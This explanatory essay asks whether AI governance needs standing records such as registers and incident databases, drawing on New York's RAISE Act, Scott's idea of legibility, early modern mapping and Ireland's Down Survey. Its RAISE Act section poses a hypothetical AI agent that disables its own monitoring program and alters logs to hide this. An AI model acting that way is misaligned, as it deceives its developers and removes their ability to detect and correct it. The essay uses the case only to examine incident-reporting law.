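# Which records AI governance needs before it can govern: registers, inventories and incident databases

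## Why rules depend on records

AI governance means making and applying rules for artificial intelligence, including rules on who may build powerful systems, what they must disclose about them, and what happens when a system does harm. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026), puts the number of AI bills in US state legislatures at over 1,000 by mid-2025. She argues that the debate has focused mostly on what the rules should be and neglected the machinery for applying them. Much of that machinery is record-keeping, such as official lists of companies and models, lists of the AI systems an agency uses, and collections of accident reports. It is still disputed whether governments must build such records before they can govern AI.

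An AI *model* is a very large mathematical function. It takes in text or images as numbers and performs an enormous number of multiplications and additions on them, and a computer turns the results back into text or images. A learning algorithm, rather than a programmer, finds these operations by trial and error, adjusting billions of internal numbers (the *weights*) until the outputs come close to what the developer wants. A *training run* is one period of this adjustment. *Compute* means the computing work this takes, or the hardware that does it. Engineers measure a run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations it performs on decimal numbers. An *AI agent* is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision, using tools such as a web browser.

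### From statute to fine

From 1 January 2027, New York State's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* will require companies that build the most powerful models to report a serious incident to the state within 72 hours. California's comparable law allows 15 days, according to the sponsor's statement in the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*.

Suppose a company's engineers use an agent to maintain its software. At 9 a.m. on a Monday, one of them finds that over the weekend the agent switched off the program that monitors it, then altered the logs to hide this. The engineer immediately recognizes how serious this is. Must the company report it to New York by 9 a.m. on Thursday, and what happens if it doesn't?

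An official would first have to establish whether the Act applies. It covers *frontier models*, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning. A developer running 10,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would reach that threshold in roughly four months. To settle this, the official would need the developer's own training log. The Act does not list the operation count among the things a developer must publish or file, although the state office that runs the scheme can ask for more information.

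The event must also qualify as a "critical safety incident". The Act lists four kinds, and three of them require actual harm: someone steals or tampers with the weights and a person is killed or injured, a developer loses control of a model with the same result, or a catastrophic risk (more than fifty people killed or seriously injured, or over a billion dollars in property losses) materializes and causes harm. The weekend agent could fall only under the fourth, which covers a model that deceives its own developer to subvert monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Someone has to read the agent's activity logs to decide whether it meets that definition, and the company holds those logs too.

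The duty to report falls on every *frontier developer*, meaning anyone who has trained a frontier model or started to. Only *large* frontier developers, whose revenue together with that of their affiliates passed $500 million in the previous calendar year, can be fined for failing to report. Legislators originally defined large developers by compute and switched to revenue in a later amendment, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. Using revenue makes enforcement easier, since companies already work it out for accounts and tax returns. The state will also have its own record of large developers, because each must file a statement of its names, addresses, owners and contact people, and may not operate a frontier model in New York without one.

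Noticing the breach is harder, because it consists of a failure to report. Under the Act's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), the reporting period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. If the company keeps quiet, the office's files look the same as if nothing had happened, so officials need a second record to detect the missing report. Members of the public can send in reports, which the office may review but does not have to. Large developers must also submit confidential summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. A whistleblower might also come forward. In the weekend case, quite possibly nobody outside the company would ever know.

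If somebody does find out, the state attorney general has to prove when the interval began and that no report came before it ended. The attorney general's office set up a dedicated unit for these cases in November 2026, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). The office can use its own intake log to show that no report had come by Thursday morning, but it has to establish the Monday start from the company's messages, support tickets and system logs. The Act requires developers who publish redacted documents to keep the unredacted originals for five years, but it has no matching requirement to keep incident logs.

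If a violation is proven, *Section 1427 Violations* (2026) allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, depending on severity. Telling a first violation from a later one requires a record of past violations. A frontier developer below the revenue threshold has the same 72-hour deadline but faces no penalty under that section. The Act also doesn't give injured people a right to sue over a violation.

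So the state holds a list of large developers, an intake log and a case file. The facts that would decide the weekend case (how much compute was used, what the agent did, who knew and when) are in records that the company makes and keeps for its own purposes.

### Representation, legibility and kinds of record

A government can have broad jurisdiction but little enforcement. *Jurisdiction* is the recognised authority to make and apply rules over certain people, things or places. New York, for example, asserts it over frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly within the state. *Enforcement* means detecting that someone broke a rule, proving it, and imposing a consequence.

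The officials in the example don't need to see the agent or the training run because they work from *representations*, records that stand for things in the world and let people act on them without seeing them. Maps, lists and databases are all representations, and all of them leave out most of the world. *Seeing Like a State* (1998), by the political scientist James C. Scott, starts from this idea to explain how modern states gained power over their populations. In his account, states sought *legibility*, the extent to which a state can identify and measure what it governs from its own records.

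Scott set out to explain why states so often treat people who move around as enemies. He came to see efforts to settle them as part of a broader attempt to arrange the population so that officials could more easily tax it, conscript it and keep it from rebelling. The premodern state, he writes, was "partially blind". Its officials knew little about their subjects' wealth, landholdings, harvests, whereabouts or even identity, and had no common measure for the little they knew. Permanent surnames, standard weights, population registers and the *cadastre* (an official record of each land parcel's location, size, value and owner) were all remedies. In each case officials took a practice that made sense mainly to locals and imposed on it a standard grid that clerks at the centre could read.

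Scott adds in Cato Unbound's *The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010) that the state was blind partly because local elites deliberately kept their societies opaque, as a defence against demands from above. Legibility also means losing detail, since a state sees a few features clearly by ignoring the rest. In Scott's best-known example, German foresters reduced a forest to its yield of saleable timber.

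Hadfield applies the word to AI, arguing that most of it was quite legible to governments until late 2022. A bank's credit-scoring model or a hospital's tumour classifier did one job, within a firm that officials could already identify. Large language models are less legible for several reasons. They are general-purpose, so no list of uses can contain them. Their developers cannot fully explain or predict what they do. Private companies make the most advanced ones and keep their methods as trade secrets, whereas a researcher can buy a car and take it apart to learn how it behaves. Most of what governments know about these models is what the companies have chosen to tell them.

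A record that many officials will share also has to be *replicable*, meaning that different competent people, working separately, would fill it in the same way. In *Seeing Like a State*, Scott cites the historian Theodore Porter's observation that officials have good reason to prefer a precise, standard measure to a more accurate one, because accuracy is of little use if nobody elsewhere can repeat the procedure. New York's threshold of 10^26 operations looks like a choice of this sort. Operation counts probably track danger only roughly, but two auditors with the same logs and the same counting rules should reach about the same number. The same auditors could easily disagree about whether the weekend agent's logs demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

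The AI records under dispute differ mainly in what depends on them. A *register* is an official list in which a person or thing must appear, with legal consequences if it does not. New York's filings by large developers amount to one. An *inventory* is an organisation's or government's list of what it has or uses, such as a city's list of the AI tools its departments have bought. No permission depends on it. An *incident database* is a structured collection of reports of harm or near-harm involving AI. New York's 72-hour reports could become one, though the Act exempts them from public-records requests and gives outsiders only anonymised, aggregated information, in yearly reports from 2028.

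### The claim, and three readings of "before"

The claim that records must come before governing can be set out as an argument:

1. To enforce a rule, an authority must be able to say what the rule covers, who must answer for it, and whether someone broke it.
2. An authority cannot directly observe most of what it governs, so it has to settle these questions from representations.
3. Where many officials, companies and courts must rely on the same representations, these have to be shared and replicable.
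4. For much of AI, shared and replicable representations do not yet exist.
5. Therefore governments must build shared, replicable records of AI before they can govern it.

Most of the disagreement is about the step from premise 2 to premise 3. A prosecutor who seizes one company's logs has a representation, perhaps a sufficient one, but nobody else shares it, and it became an official record only when the case began. Someone who thinks case files are enough can accept the opening premises and still reject the conclusion. People also use the word "before", which appears in the conclusion, in at least three senses.

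The *necessity* reading holds that governments cannot enforce rules on AI without shared records, regardless of which comes first. A legislature could create the rule and the record in a single statute, as New York did. The best evidence for this reading would be rules that went unenforced for lack of a record and were enforced once officials made one, with little else changing. A government that enforced a rule widely and consistently over things it had never listed would count heavily against it. Every prosecution produces paperwork, so if any paperwork counts as "the record", the reading becomes true by definition and is of no use to a legislator. For the reading to be worth testing, "the record" has to mean a standing record, one that exists apart from any particular case.

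The *sequence* reading makes the stronger claim that governments should build the records before they write the substantive rules. Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly come close to it in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (2023), where they write that wise and legitimate governance of AI "begins with registration". Cases where the record came first and good rules followed would support this reading if similar cases showed legislators writing rules without records and the rules working badly. A substantial history of taxes, courts or prohibitions that came first, with officials compiling lists afterwards to serve them, would count against it. A duty to register is itself a rule, with penalties, and some authority has to be able to enforce it. Defenders of the sequence reading therefore have to say that a state can enforce this minimal rule with almost no records, and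 that more demanding rules should wait.

On another reading, *co-growth*, crude rules produce rough records, the records reveal problems with the rules, and better rules require better records. The New York Act contains a small loop of this kind, since the office's yearly report must include any changes to the law that the office recommends. Histories in which rules and records improve by turns would support this reading. A register that did its job without successive revisions, or rules that matured while their records stayed poor, would count against it. But a story of mutual growth can fit almost any history after the fact. A more precise version would predict that records improve where officials use them for enforcement and deteriorate where nobody does.

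If records must come before rules, a legislature should hold back most substantive rules until a register is running. If rules need records but the records don't have to come first, it can pass the rules and set up the register together. If rules and records develop together, it can start with rules that everyone expects to be wrong in places.

Hadfield explains the 2023 proposal with a short argument for records: "you can't regulate what you can't see". An official who does not know that a model exists cannot ask who built it or what tests it passed, and cannot tell whether a developer that reports nothing is following the rules or breaking them.

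One objection to the claim that rules depend on records is that authorities act on partial knowledge all the time. Police investigate fraud without a register of fraudsters. The rulers Scott describes collected taxes despite knowing only part of what they governed, though he calls their interventions "often crude and self-defeating". His 2010 essay describes officials who demanded too much and provoked flight or revolt, or who left available resources untouched. Hadfield and colleagues themselves grant that existing laws already prohibit many of the most troubling things people could do with these models. The legal scholar Fleur Johns goes further, arguing that governing no longer requires legibility in Scott's sense.

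AI rules like New York's are too new to show which of these positions is right. But rulers have mapped and surveyed land for centuries, and historians can check the results.

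## How maps changed what rulers claimed authority over

On a modern political map, every piece of land belongs to one state, and a line shows where that state ends. Hardly any ruler in medieval Europe would have described a kingdom that way. The political scientist Jordan Branch (2013) argues in *The Cartographic State* that later rulers did so largely because of printed maps. In Scott's account, states make records to see and control what they already rule. Branch, by contrast, claims that people drew maps for other purposes, mostly to sell them, and that over two or three centuries the maps changed what rulers thought there was to rule.

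### Ruling from lists

A medieval king held a collection of separate claims rather than an area. The king of France owned some parts of the country personally and held others through vassals, lords who had sworn loyalty to him in return for land. A vassal could swear loyalty to more than one lord and owed military service to each. *Authority, sovereignty, and international change*, a chapter of the same book, describes authority that was strong around a centre and weakened outward into loosely controlled frontier zones.

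Text suited claims like these because a list can put a town, a tax and an office side by side. In 843 the Treaty of Verdun split Charlemagne's empire among his three grandsons. The negotiators worked from an exhaustive list of rights, offices and revenues, although historical atlases show the result as three blocks of colour. They wanted the shares to match in income and in the lucrative posts each ruler could give to nobles.

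Maps played almost no part in medieval rule. The sociologist Michael Biggs describes medieval Christendom as "essentially a mapless world" in *Putting the State on the Map* (1999). Rulers knew their land mostly by riding through it. King John of England, for example, spent less than four weeks of 1205 in London or Westminster. Travellers used itineraries, which listed the places along a route and the time between them but did not show where the places lay relative to one another. The world maps that hung in cathedrals often had Jerusalem at the centre and showed Noah's Ark alongside Alexander the Great. Sea charts sometimes marked a town with its ruler's flag but did not show how far inland his authority extended.

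Governing this way made some disputes hard to resolve. During the Hundred Years War, French and English negotiators sometimes agreed on who should get what but still could not settle, because the local lords refused to accept that either side had the right to assign them. But rulers still relied on records. French kings kept enormous archives of written inventories covering every right and privilege they claimed, and these existed before any particular dispute. Medieval rule therefore gives little reason to think officials can do without standing records, though it is good evidence that the records don't have to be maps.

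### From the atlas to the treaty

At the start of the fifteenth century, scholars looking for Greek manuscripts in Constantinople found Ptolemy's second-century *Geography*. It explained how to locate any place by latitude and longitude, and how to project the round earth onto a flat sheet. Western Europe had a Latin translation by 1415, and printers in Bologna published an edition with maps in 1477. According to Branch, only a few thousand maps were in circulation in Europe before 1470, compared with millions in the sixteenth century.

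Unlike the older maps, these placed land on a grid of latitude and longitude, where no place is special and even somewhere nobody has visited has coordinates. The grid made space a uniform surface that mapmakers could divide with lines. They also had a commercial reason to divide it. Rich customers bought maps largely for their looks, and adding colour by hand after printing was an easy way to make a map worth more. By the middle of the seventeenth century, nearly all atlas maps had boundary lines. They showed Germany and Italy as bounded areas too, although neither had a unified government.

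One survey shows clearly how mapping changed the older kind of authority. In 1608 the French crown sent Claude de Chastillon to establish the border between France and the duchy of Lorraine. He asked about feudal allegiance, who owed taxes to whom, and which courts heard cases, and he produced a written report and maps. He reported that at Passavant the château belonged to Lorraine but the town and the wood were French. The village of Martinvelle was partly French and partly Lorrain, and every household there owed tax to the king of France. The map showed Passavant as a small enclave with a château at its southern end, and it placed all of Martinvelle in Lorraine.

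Branch concedes that a cartographer could have drawn overlapping rights. Early modern cartographers did not, because drawing a single line was much easier.

Treaties still defined territory by listing places and rights more than a century after atlases began showing Europe as a set of bounded areas. When France and Spain made peace in 1559, Spain gave back "S. Quentin, Le Catelet and Ham, with their dependencies". The Treaty of Münster (1648) does not mention maps, although it was part of the Peace of Westphalia, which textbooks often treat as the birth of the modern state system. It names a town, then lists the jurisdictions, resources and privileges attached to it, and anything the drafters left out did not change hands. In 1659 France and Spain declared the Pyrenees their natural frontier, but they still divided the land by assigning towns to each side. *Borders and Boundaries* (Goettlich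 and Branch, 2021) points out that even the Peace of Utrecht in 1713 specified authority within Europe by lists of places, jurisdictions and objects.

The wording changed over the following hundred years. In the mid-1700s the jurists Emer de Vattel and Christian Wolff were among the first to write of territorial boundaries as the place where sovereignty takes effect. In the 1770s and 1780s the French foreign ministry signed more than a dozen treaties fixing boundaries with France's neighbours, and divided properties that straddled the lines. The treaties of 1814–15, which settled Europe after Napoleon, describe boundaries at length, refer to maps where they existed and call for new ones where they did not, and grant the land inside "in full sovereignty and property". They also cancel rights that crossed the new lines. The kings of Prussia and Saxony, for example, each gave up all feudal rights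 they might have beyond the new frontier between them.

Rulers were slow to put these claims into practice and sometimes met resistance. France and Spain marked out their border in the Pyrenees in the late eighteenth century despite protests from local elites, and parts of it stayed vague until late in the nineteenth.

If Branch has the order right, commercial printers were the first to show Europe as a set of bounded territories. Governments at first bought or collated printed maps, and only began sponsoring surveys of whole kingdoms in the late seventeenth century. France's first complete set of survey-based maps did not appear until 1744. This history also suggests that some kinds of authority can lose standing because the usual form of record has no place for them. As people increasingly pictured politics through maps, rights that maps did not show, such as feudal rights, came to look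 like anomalies for negotiators to remove, without anyone having to show that they were invalid. An official form with a single box for "owner" can weaken shared ownership in a similar way.

### Does the order in time show cause?

The geographer Peter J. Taylor, reviewing the book in *The Cartographic Journal*, called its argument distinctive and recommended it to others. Because the borders appeared on maps before they appeared in treaties and then in practice, mapmakers can't have been copying borders that already existed. But something else could have caused both the maps and the borders, or rulers might have drawn lines anyway. The French boundary treaties came about two centuries after the first bounded atlas maps, which leaves plenty of time for other causes.

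Branch's argument that maps changed treaties by changing how rulers thought also has a gap. He holds that the shift in thinking happened over generations without people noticing it, so letters and diaries may never mention it. He infers the new ideas largely from the wording of treaties, which is also much of what those ideas are meant to explain.

The main rival explanations start from power and money. In Charles Tilly's account, probably the best known, wars became more expensive, rulers needed revenue, and the states that were best at extracting it survived. Hendrik Spruyt argued that territorial states organised trade better than city-states and leagues of cities could. Branch accepts that such pressures favoured large, centralised states, but replies that they don't explain why borders became lines, since a ruler can raise taxes and armies from a list of towns. This reply is good, though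 perhaps incomplete. Even without maps, a state that taxes every household directly, rather than through local lords, might well want to know exactly where its households end and its neighbour's begin.

Biggs's earlier article also argues that maps helped form the modern state, but it shows rulers much more involved from the start. Around 1495 a French king commissioned a map of Italy that marked the Alpine passes an army could use. In the 1530s Henry VIII, fearing invasion, had the English coast mapped. Elizabeth I's minister Lord Burghley used maps to locate possible rebels, assess taxes and set the boundaries of administrative units. In the 1650s the English government mapped confiscated Irish land in the Down Survey. Most of these maps did not cover a whole realm, so they don't contradict the claim that states were late to survey whole realms, but they make it harder to argue that maps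 entered politics from outside.

The most direct test of whether maps led to linear borders comes from North America. *The Colonial Origins of Modern Territoriality* (Goettlich 2021) examines all thirteen boundaries that England's mainland colonies had surveyed between themselves by 1741, when every colony had at least one linear border. If maps were responsible, colonial officials should have been looking at maps that showed borders before the first surveys, in 1657, 1668 and 1684. There is very little sign that they were. Only nine maps made in the colonies before 1642 survive. John Smith's widely circulated maps of Virginia and New England show no borders. The first map published in New England, in 1677, shows only boundaries that Massachusetts surveyors had already located on the ground.

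Goettlich argues that the lines came from property surveying. Settlers wanted clear title to land, and their governments wanted fewer lawsuits. Virginia's assembly ordered a survey of every planter's property in 1624, more than forty years before Virginia first surveyed its boundary with Maryland. In all thirteen cases, property surveying was well established on both sides before the colonies tried to survey the boundary between them. In twelve, the surveying team included someone with substantial experience of surveying property (the exception is the first, whose surveyor is unknown). In eleven, there was an identifiable dispute over who owned particular land. Virginia's lead commissioner wrote that before the 1728 survey of the line between Virginia and North Carolina, people on the frontier "took out Patents by guess" from one colony or the other. A settler who guessed wrong might have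 to pay for the same land twice.

Tilly's explanation fits this setting no better. Taxes were low, and eight of the thirteen boundaries offered no obvious gain in revenue. In four of those eight, one colony accepted the other's entire claim, so the colony that conceded could not have been hoping to tax the disputed land.

Branch argues that maps were necessary for the modern system of states, but not sufficient. The colonies are strong evidence that people can arrive at linear borders without printed maps. They are weaker evidence about Europe, where maps were plentiful and property surveys had a smaller place in public life, and Goettlich grants that some settlers may have seen maps with borders before they emigrated. The evidence undermines the special importance of the atlas, but both accounts still give a large role to representations. Surveyors who had spent decades turning fields into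 measured parcels, with the bounds entered in official books, did the same to the edges of colonies.

Some well-mapped places also had few linear borders. *The rise of linear borders in world politics* (Goettlich, 2019) reports that European empires avoided defining borders around their coastal possessions in Africa for most of the nineteenth century. On Western maps of the continent from the 1890s, some colours still fade out at the edges and some borders stop abruptly. The article attributes the worldwide spread of linear borders to "rationalisation", Max Weber's word for the long shift from local or traditional knowledge to general, calculable rules. This explanation fits the timing better, since linear borders became a global expectation only in the late nineteenth century. But the concept is so broad that it's hard to say what evidence would count against it. When the critic and the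 author wrote together in 2021, they agreed that nobody had yet properly explained why linear borders became universal.

### Siam

Western mapping arrived in Siam, now Thailand, late and all at once. The historian Thongchai Winichakul's *Siam Mapped* (1994) is the classic study. The Siamese court understood power as radiating from a centre and was less concerned with its loosely defined frontiers. King Rama IV (reigned 1851–1868) introduced Western geography through new schools and government institutions, despite resistance from the elite. Within a few decades, Siam's rulers were using the new ideas to negotiate with Britain and France and to impose central control on border regions that had previously run their own affairs.

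The speed of the change in Siam supports Branch, who uses the case to show how modern maps affect a society with a different idea of space. But colonial powers were expanding toward Siam at the same time and insisting on fixed boundaries, which gave the king good reason to adopt them whether or not maps changed how he imagined territory. The part of the European story about commercial printers also doesn't apply, because the Siamese state imported mapping deliberately.

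In 1875, British officials asked the rulers of several Malay states where their boundaries lay. One said his was at the furthest point on a river where people could hear a gunshot from a particular hill. Another said that a traveller who washed their hair before setting out would reach the boundary with it still wet. Neighbours could live with these definitions, and probably had for a long time. But two surveyors with different guns, or hair that dried at different rates, would put the boundary in different places, and colonial officials who had never been there couldn't use such definitions.

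### Lines and lists

Maps and surveys let rulers claim places they could not name, because a line covers everything on one side of it, including hamlets that no negotiator has heard of. A list covers only what its author thought to include, as the drafters at Münster knew. Anyone with the survey can also settle a dispute by working out which side of the line a farm is on, without knowing who swore loyalty to whom. New York's threshold of 10^26 operations has the same advantage over a list of named models, because it applies to models that nobody has built yet.

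Rulers can also set a boundary before anyone knows exactly where it falls on the ground. Officials originally set Pennsylvania's southern boundary at 40 degrees north, then discovered that Philadelphia, the colony's main city, lay south of it. A later settlement used a circle with a twelve-mile radius around the town of New Castle, which turned out to leave a thin wedge of land outside Pennsylvania, Maryland and Delaware. The wedge became part of Delaware only in 1921. The record and the rules seem to have developed together, rather than the rules being built on a finished record. Bueno Lacy and van Houtum (2025) argue in *Borders have never been linear* that even today no border is as simple as the line that represents it.

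Maps helped to change what rulers could claim, and in time narrowed it to land inside a boundary. They were much less useful for collecting what rulers were owed. A tax official who relied on Chastillon's map would have placed Martinvelle in Lorraine and collected nothing there, although the written report recorded that every household owed tax to the king of France.

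## How a land survey became an enforceable record

An official who wants to tax land, or pay a debt with it, needs a record that ties each piece of ground to a person. In the early 1650s the English government had no such record for most of Ireland. It needed one because it had promised Irish land to its soldiers, who were owed years of wages, and to the merchants and politicians, known as *adventurers*, who had lent money for the conquest. William Petty ran the survey that settled these debts. He called it the *Down Survey* because his men plotted every measurement down on paper.

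### A law without a map

Parliament in London started borrowing against Irish land in March 1642, a few months after Catholics in Ulster rose against English rule. It promised lenders the estates that the rebels would forfeit when defeated. Oliver Cromwell invaded Ireland in August 1649 with 12,000 troops. Between 1650 and 1652, up to a quarter of Ireland's population died from deliberate famine and the diseases that came with it, according to Trinity College Dublin's *The Cromwellian Conquest*.

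In August 1652 Parliament passed *An Act for the Setling of Ireland* (British History Online), which set penalties for different groups of people. Commanders of the defeated armies were banished and lost two-thirds of their estates. Catholic landowners who fell into none of the act's other groups lost a third, unless they had shown "constant good Affection" to the English Commonwealth. People who had no land and less than £10 in goods were pardoned if they submitted. The act also let the state choose where in Ireland an owner's remaining share would be. In 1653 the government ordered Catholic landowners to move to Connacht, the poorest and most isolated of the four provinces, and Catholics ended up with no land east of the river Shannon.

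A second law, the *Act for the speedy and effectual Satisfaction of the Adventurers* of September 1653, set the rates at which land would settle debts. A thousand acres cleared £600 of debt in Leinster, £450 in Munster and £200 in Ulster, so the state could settle a £45 debt to a soldier with 100 acres in Munster or 225 in Ulster. The act set aside the forfeited land in ten counties, half for the adventurers and half for the soldiers, and divided it by drawing lots.

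Until somebody measured the land, the soldiers held only *debentures*, paper promises of a set amount of land. The 1653 act forbade them to sell these before taking possession unless the commander-in-chief gave permission, and made unauthorised sales void. Many sold anyway. Prendergast (1997), in *The Down Survey of Ireland*, reports that they feared the land would run out or lose value, and that officers and speculators bought the debentures cheaply and built up huge estates. An act of 1657 upheld debenture sales along with the rest of the settlement. The delay in surveying therefore affected who ended up with the land.

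### Chains, squares and examiners

Officials first tried using written descriptions. For the *Civil Survey* of 1654–56, they questioned local people, many of them Catholic landowners, and gathered deeds, rent rolls and earlier surveys. They recorded who had owned each piece of land in 1641, the owner's religion, the land's value and a written description of its boundaries. History Ireland's *The Down Survey of Ireland project* explains that many of the new owners considered the survey inaccurate. They had some reason to be suspicious, since it relied on the records of the people they were replacing.

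The plan of Benjamin Worsley, the surveyor general, to map the forfeited land would have taken 13 years. Petty, a 31-year-old army physician, attacked it as too expensive and pointed out that it included no checks on accuracy. He offered to finish the ten counties in under two years, for £7 3s 4d per thousand acres of profitable land and £3 per thousand acres of unprofitable land. The higher rate comes to less than two pence an acre, or about 1.6 per cent of the price at which the state was handing out land in Munster. The government accepted, and work began on 1 February 1655.

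Petty employed about a thousand people, forty of them clerks at his headquarters in Dublin. Most of the field staff came from disbanded infantry, and few had surveyed before. The legal historian Komel, in *Petty's instruments* (2024), describes how Petty enabled them to do the work by splitting the surveyor's craft into small tasks and training each man for one.

The fieldworkers first had to find the edges of each property. The Civil Survey gave them a rough idea of what to look for, but they were strangers and needed local guides. Most of these guides were Catholics who had just lost their own land, and officials forced, bribed or otherwise persuaded them to point out the boundary marks. In Eliogarty, a district of Tipperary, the conquest had left no Irish inhabitants who knew the country, so the government had to bring some deported families back to their old homes, "till further order",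 to show the surveyors the boundaries.

Once a team knew the boundary, its members walked along it, measuring distances with an iron chain and directions with a *circumferentor*, a compass fitted with sights. They entered both in tables in standard field books. In Dublin, clerks drew the outline on gridded paper and counted the squares inside it, so any clerk who could count would get the same area. On the most detailed maps, one inch stood for 40 perches, a surveyor's unit of length. A square inch was therefore 40 × 40 = 1,600 square perches, or ten acres at 160 square perches to the acre. A property that filled 23½ square inches came to 235 acres.

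Eight examiners then checked the field books, maps and sums for mistakes and fraud. Petty paid the fieldworkers by the length they measured, which gave them a reason to exaggerate, but he put the examiners on yearly salaries to keep them impartial. He argued that the fieldworkers could cheat the state only in the length of their chain, because they did none of the later steps. His friend John Aubrey called them "true instruments" because they did not understand what they were doing.

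Professional surveyors complained that the soldiers were ignorant and drunk. Petty replied that a person of ordinary ability could learn in a few months what the profession had passed off as a mystery. He seems to have been largely right about measuring. Deciding whether land was "profitable" was harder to standardise, because soldiers had to judge the soil themselves. These judgments also affected Petty's earnings, since he charged more than twice as much for profitable land.

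Opponents of the settlement evidently understood that the survey would be used to carry it out, and in October 1655 alone they killed eight of Petty's surveyors. Library Ireland's *Sir William Petty* describes how a band under Donagh O'Derrick seized the surveyors near Timolin, in County Kildare, took them into the Wicklow mountains, held a makeshift court martial and executed them as accessories to robbery.

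Petty later boasted of completing in 13 months what others had expected to take more than seven years. Prendergast dates the completion of the ten counties to April 1657, 26 months after the start. The boast may refer only to the soldiers' land, since the government added the adventurers' land in 1656. Even 26 months is only a sixth of Worsley's 13 years.

Average errors on the maps ranged from about 2 to 11 per cent, so a settler recorded as holding 1,000 acres might have had 890 or 1,110. Petty limited his liability for errors to one year. Under the 1653 act, the government had three years to resurvey an allotment and take back any surplus the holder did not pay for. After that, the recorded acreage stood even if it was wrong.

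### From a parcel to an owner

Each forfeited parcel had a number on the map, and an accompanying book listed the owner's name and the acreage under the same number. Officials later combined these entries with other surveys in the *Books of Survey and Distribution*. For each parcel, the Books list its owner in 1641, the amounts of profitable and unprofitable land, and the person who received it. They cover more than 13,000 owners and 48,000 parcels, according to the Virtual Record Treasury of Ireland.

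The legal change came from *An Act for the assuring, confirming, and setling of Lands and Estates* of June 1657, not from the maps, which did not themselves transfer any land. The Act ratified the surveys and allotments already made and declared the new holders to be in "real and actual seisin and possession" (*seisin* is the legal term for possession of a freehold). Petty continued allotting parcels to soldiers until 1659.

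Conquest and the law of confiscation came first, then the survey, then the transfer of land. This is strong evidence that a government need not build its records before it writes substantive rules. Parliament passed the confiscation laws, which were clearly substantive, without knowing how many acres it was giving away.

The case gives more support to the view that enforcement requires a shared record at some point. Entitlements that had existed only on paper became farms with known boundaries soon after Petty's men measured the land. But the war had only just ended, and an army was available to evict people and supply the surveyors, so we can't tell from this case how much the record achieved by itself. The Civil Survey might even have been enough to distribute the land, though with many more lawsuits.

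Later governments kept using the record. Around 1674 the earl of Essex, then governing Ireland, commissioned a set of the Books to find "concealed lands", as the Royal Irish Academy's *Books of Survey and Distribution* recounts. Officials used another set to collect quit rent, a land tax, until the 1950s, according to Trinity College Dublin's *Related Historical Records*.

The people who lost their land through the survey had much less success in getting the law enforced. After the monarchy returned in 1660, Charles II largely confirmed the Cromwellian settlement, though from 1662 a Court of Claims heard Catholics who wanted their estates back. When the court ruled for a Catholic, the Cromwellian owner often refused to leave, and thousands of families never recovered their land. By the middle of the eighteenth century, Catholics owned as little as 3 per cent of the land in Ireland. Their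 share before the war is less certain. Trinity College Dublin's history of the conquest puts it at almost 70 per cent, but Trinity College Dublin (2013), using modern measurements of the surveyed parcels, gives 42.2 per cent for 1641, and the survey did not cover another 12 per cent of the island.

### An address for every forty acres

An Irish parcel had a name, usually that of its *townland*, the smallest unit of local administration, but finding the place still took the map or a neighbour. In the United States system, a parcel's description gives its location. Congress set up this system in the Land Ordinance of 1785, mainly to pay off its war debts by selling western land.

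The Ordinance told surveyors to divide the land into *townships* six miles square, with lines running north–south and east–west. Each township contained 36 one-mile squares, later called *sections*, of 640 acres each. Later surveys numbered the townships from an east–west *baseline* and a north–south *principal meridian*. In 1796 Congress adopted the section numbering still in use, which starts in the northeast corner and runs back and forth, row by row. From 1832 buyers could purchase as little as a quarter of a quarter section, or 40 acres.

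One such parcel, in southern Nebraska, is the northwest quarter of the southeast quarter of section 14, township 3 north, range 2 west of the Sixth Principal Meridian. Anyone can find it from the description:

- "Township 3 north" is the third row of townships above the baseline, which here is the border with Kansas. It lies 12 to 18 miles north of the line.
- "Range 2 west" is the second column of townships west of the meridian, so it lies 6 to 12 miles west.
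- Section 14 is in the third row from the top of the township and the second column from its eastern edge. That puts it 15 to 16 miles north of the baseline and 7 to 8 miles west of the meridian.
- The southeast quarter of the section is half a mile on each side and contains 160 acres.
- The northwest quarter of that is a quarter of a mile on each side and contains 40 acres. It lies between 15¼ and 15½ miles north of the baseline, and between 7¼ and 7½ miles west of the meridian.

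No other parcel has this description, and a clerk in Washington could sell it without ever having seen Nebraska.

In practice, a township can't be perfectly square, because lines that run due north get closer together, and surveyors also made mistakes. They learned to put the leftover acres in the sections along a township's northern and western edges. In 1805 Congress settled most of the remaining doubt by declaring that the corners surveyors had marked on the ground were the true corners, even if they were in the wrong place. A fixed boundary mattered more to owners than a perfectly accurate one, as with the time limits in Ireland.

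Congress also came closer than the English parliament to putting the record first, because the Ordinance required a survey before the land went on sale. But the government still had to claim the land before it could survey it. The Ordinance applied to territory "purchased of the Indian inhabitants", and several Native nations rejected the treaties on which the government based that claim. The first survey party set out from the Ohio River in September 1785 and stopped after surveying about four miles because of reports of an attack nearby. Settlers also often arrived before the surveyors, and in 1841 Congress gave many of these squatters the first right to buy the land they were living on.

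### Title by registration

The American grid shows where a parcel is but not who owns it now. The federal government recorded the first sale. After that, each owner's claim depended on a chain of deeds, usually copied into books at the county courthouse. A forged or missing deed anywhere in the chain could undo the latest purchase, so a careful buyer had to pay someone to recheck the whole chain at every sale. England had the same problem, as did the British colonies that inherited English law.

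In 1858 South Australia tried a different approach, named after Robert Torrens, the politician who promoted it. Under a *Torrens* system, a government office keeps one page for each parcel, listing its owner and any mortgages or other claims on it. A buyer becomes the legal owner when the office enters the sale, not when the seller signs or hands over a deed. In the 1971 case *Breskvar v Wall*, Australia's chief justice, Sir Garfield Barwick, called it "not a system of registration of title but a system of title by registration".

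The legal effect of registration gives buyers and lenders a reason to report changes. A buyer who pays but does not register could lose the land to somebody who buys it later and registers first. A bank usually won't lend against a house unless it can register the mortgage. People who inherit a farm and don't plan to sell it or borrow against it have less reason to register, so even a Torrens register can fall out of date.

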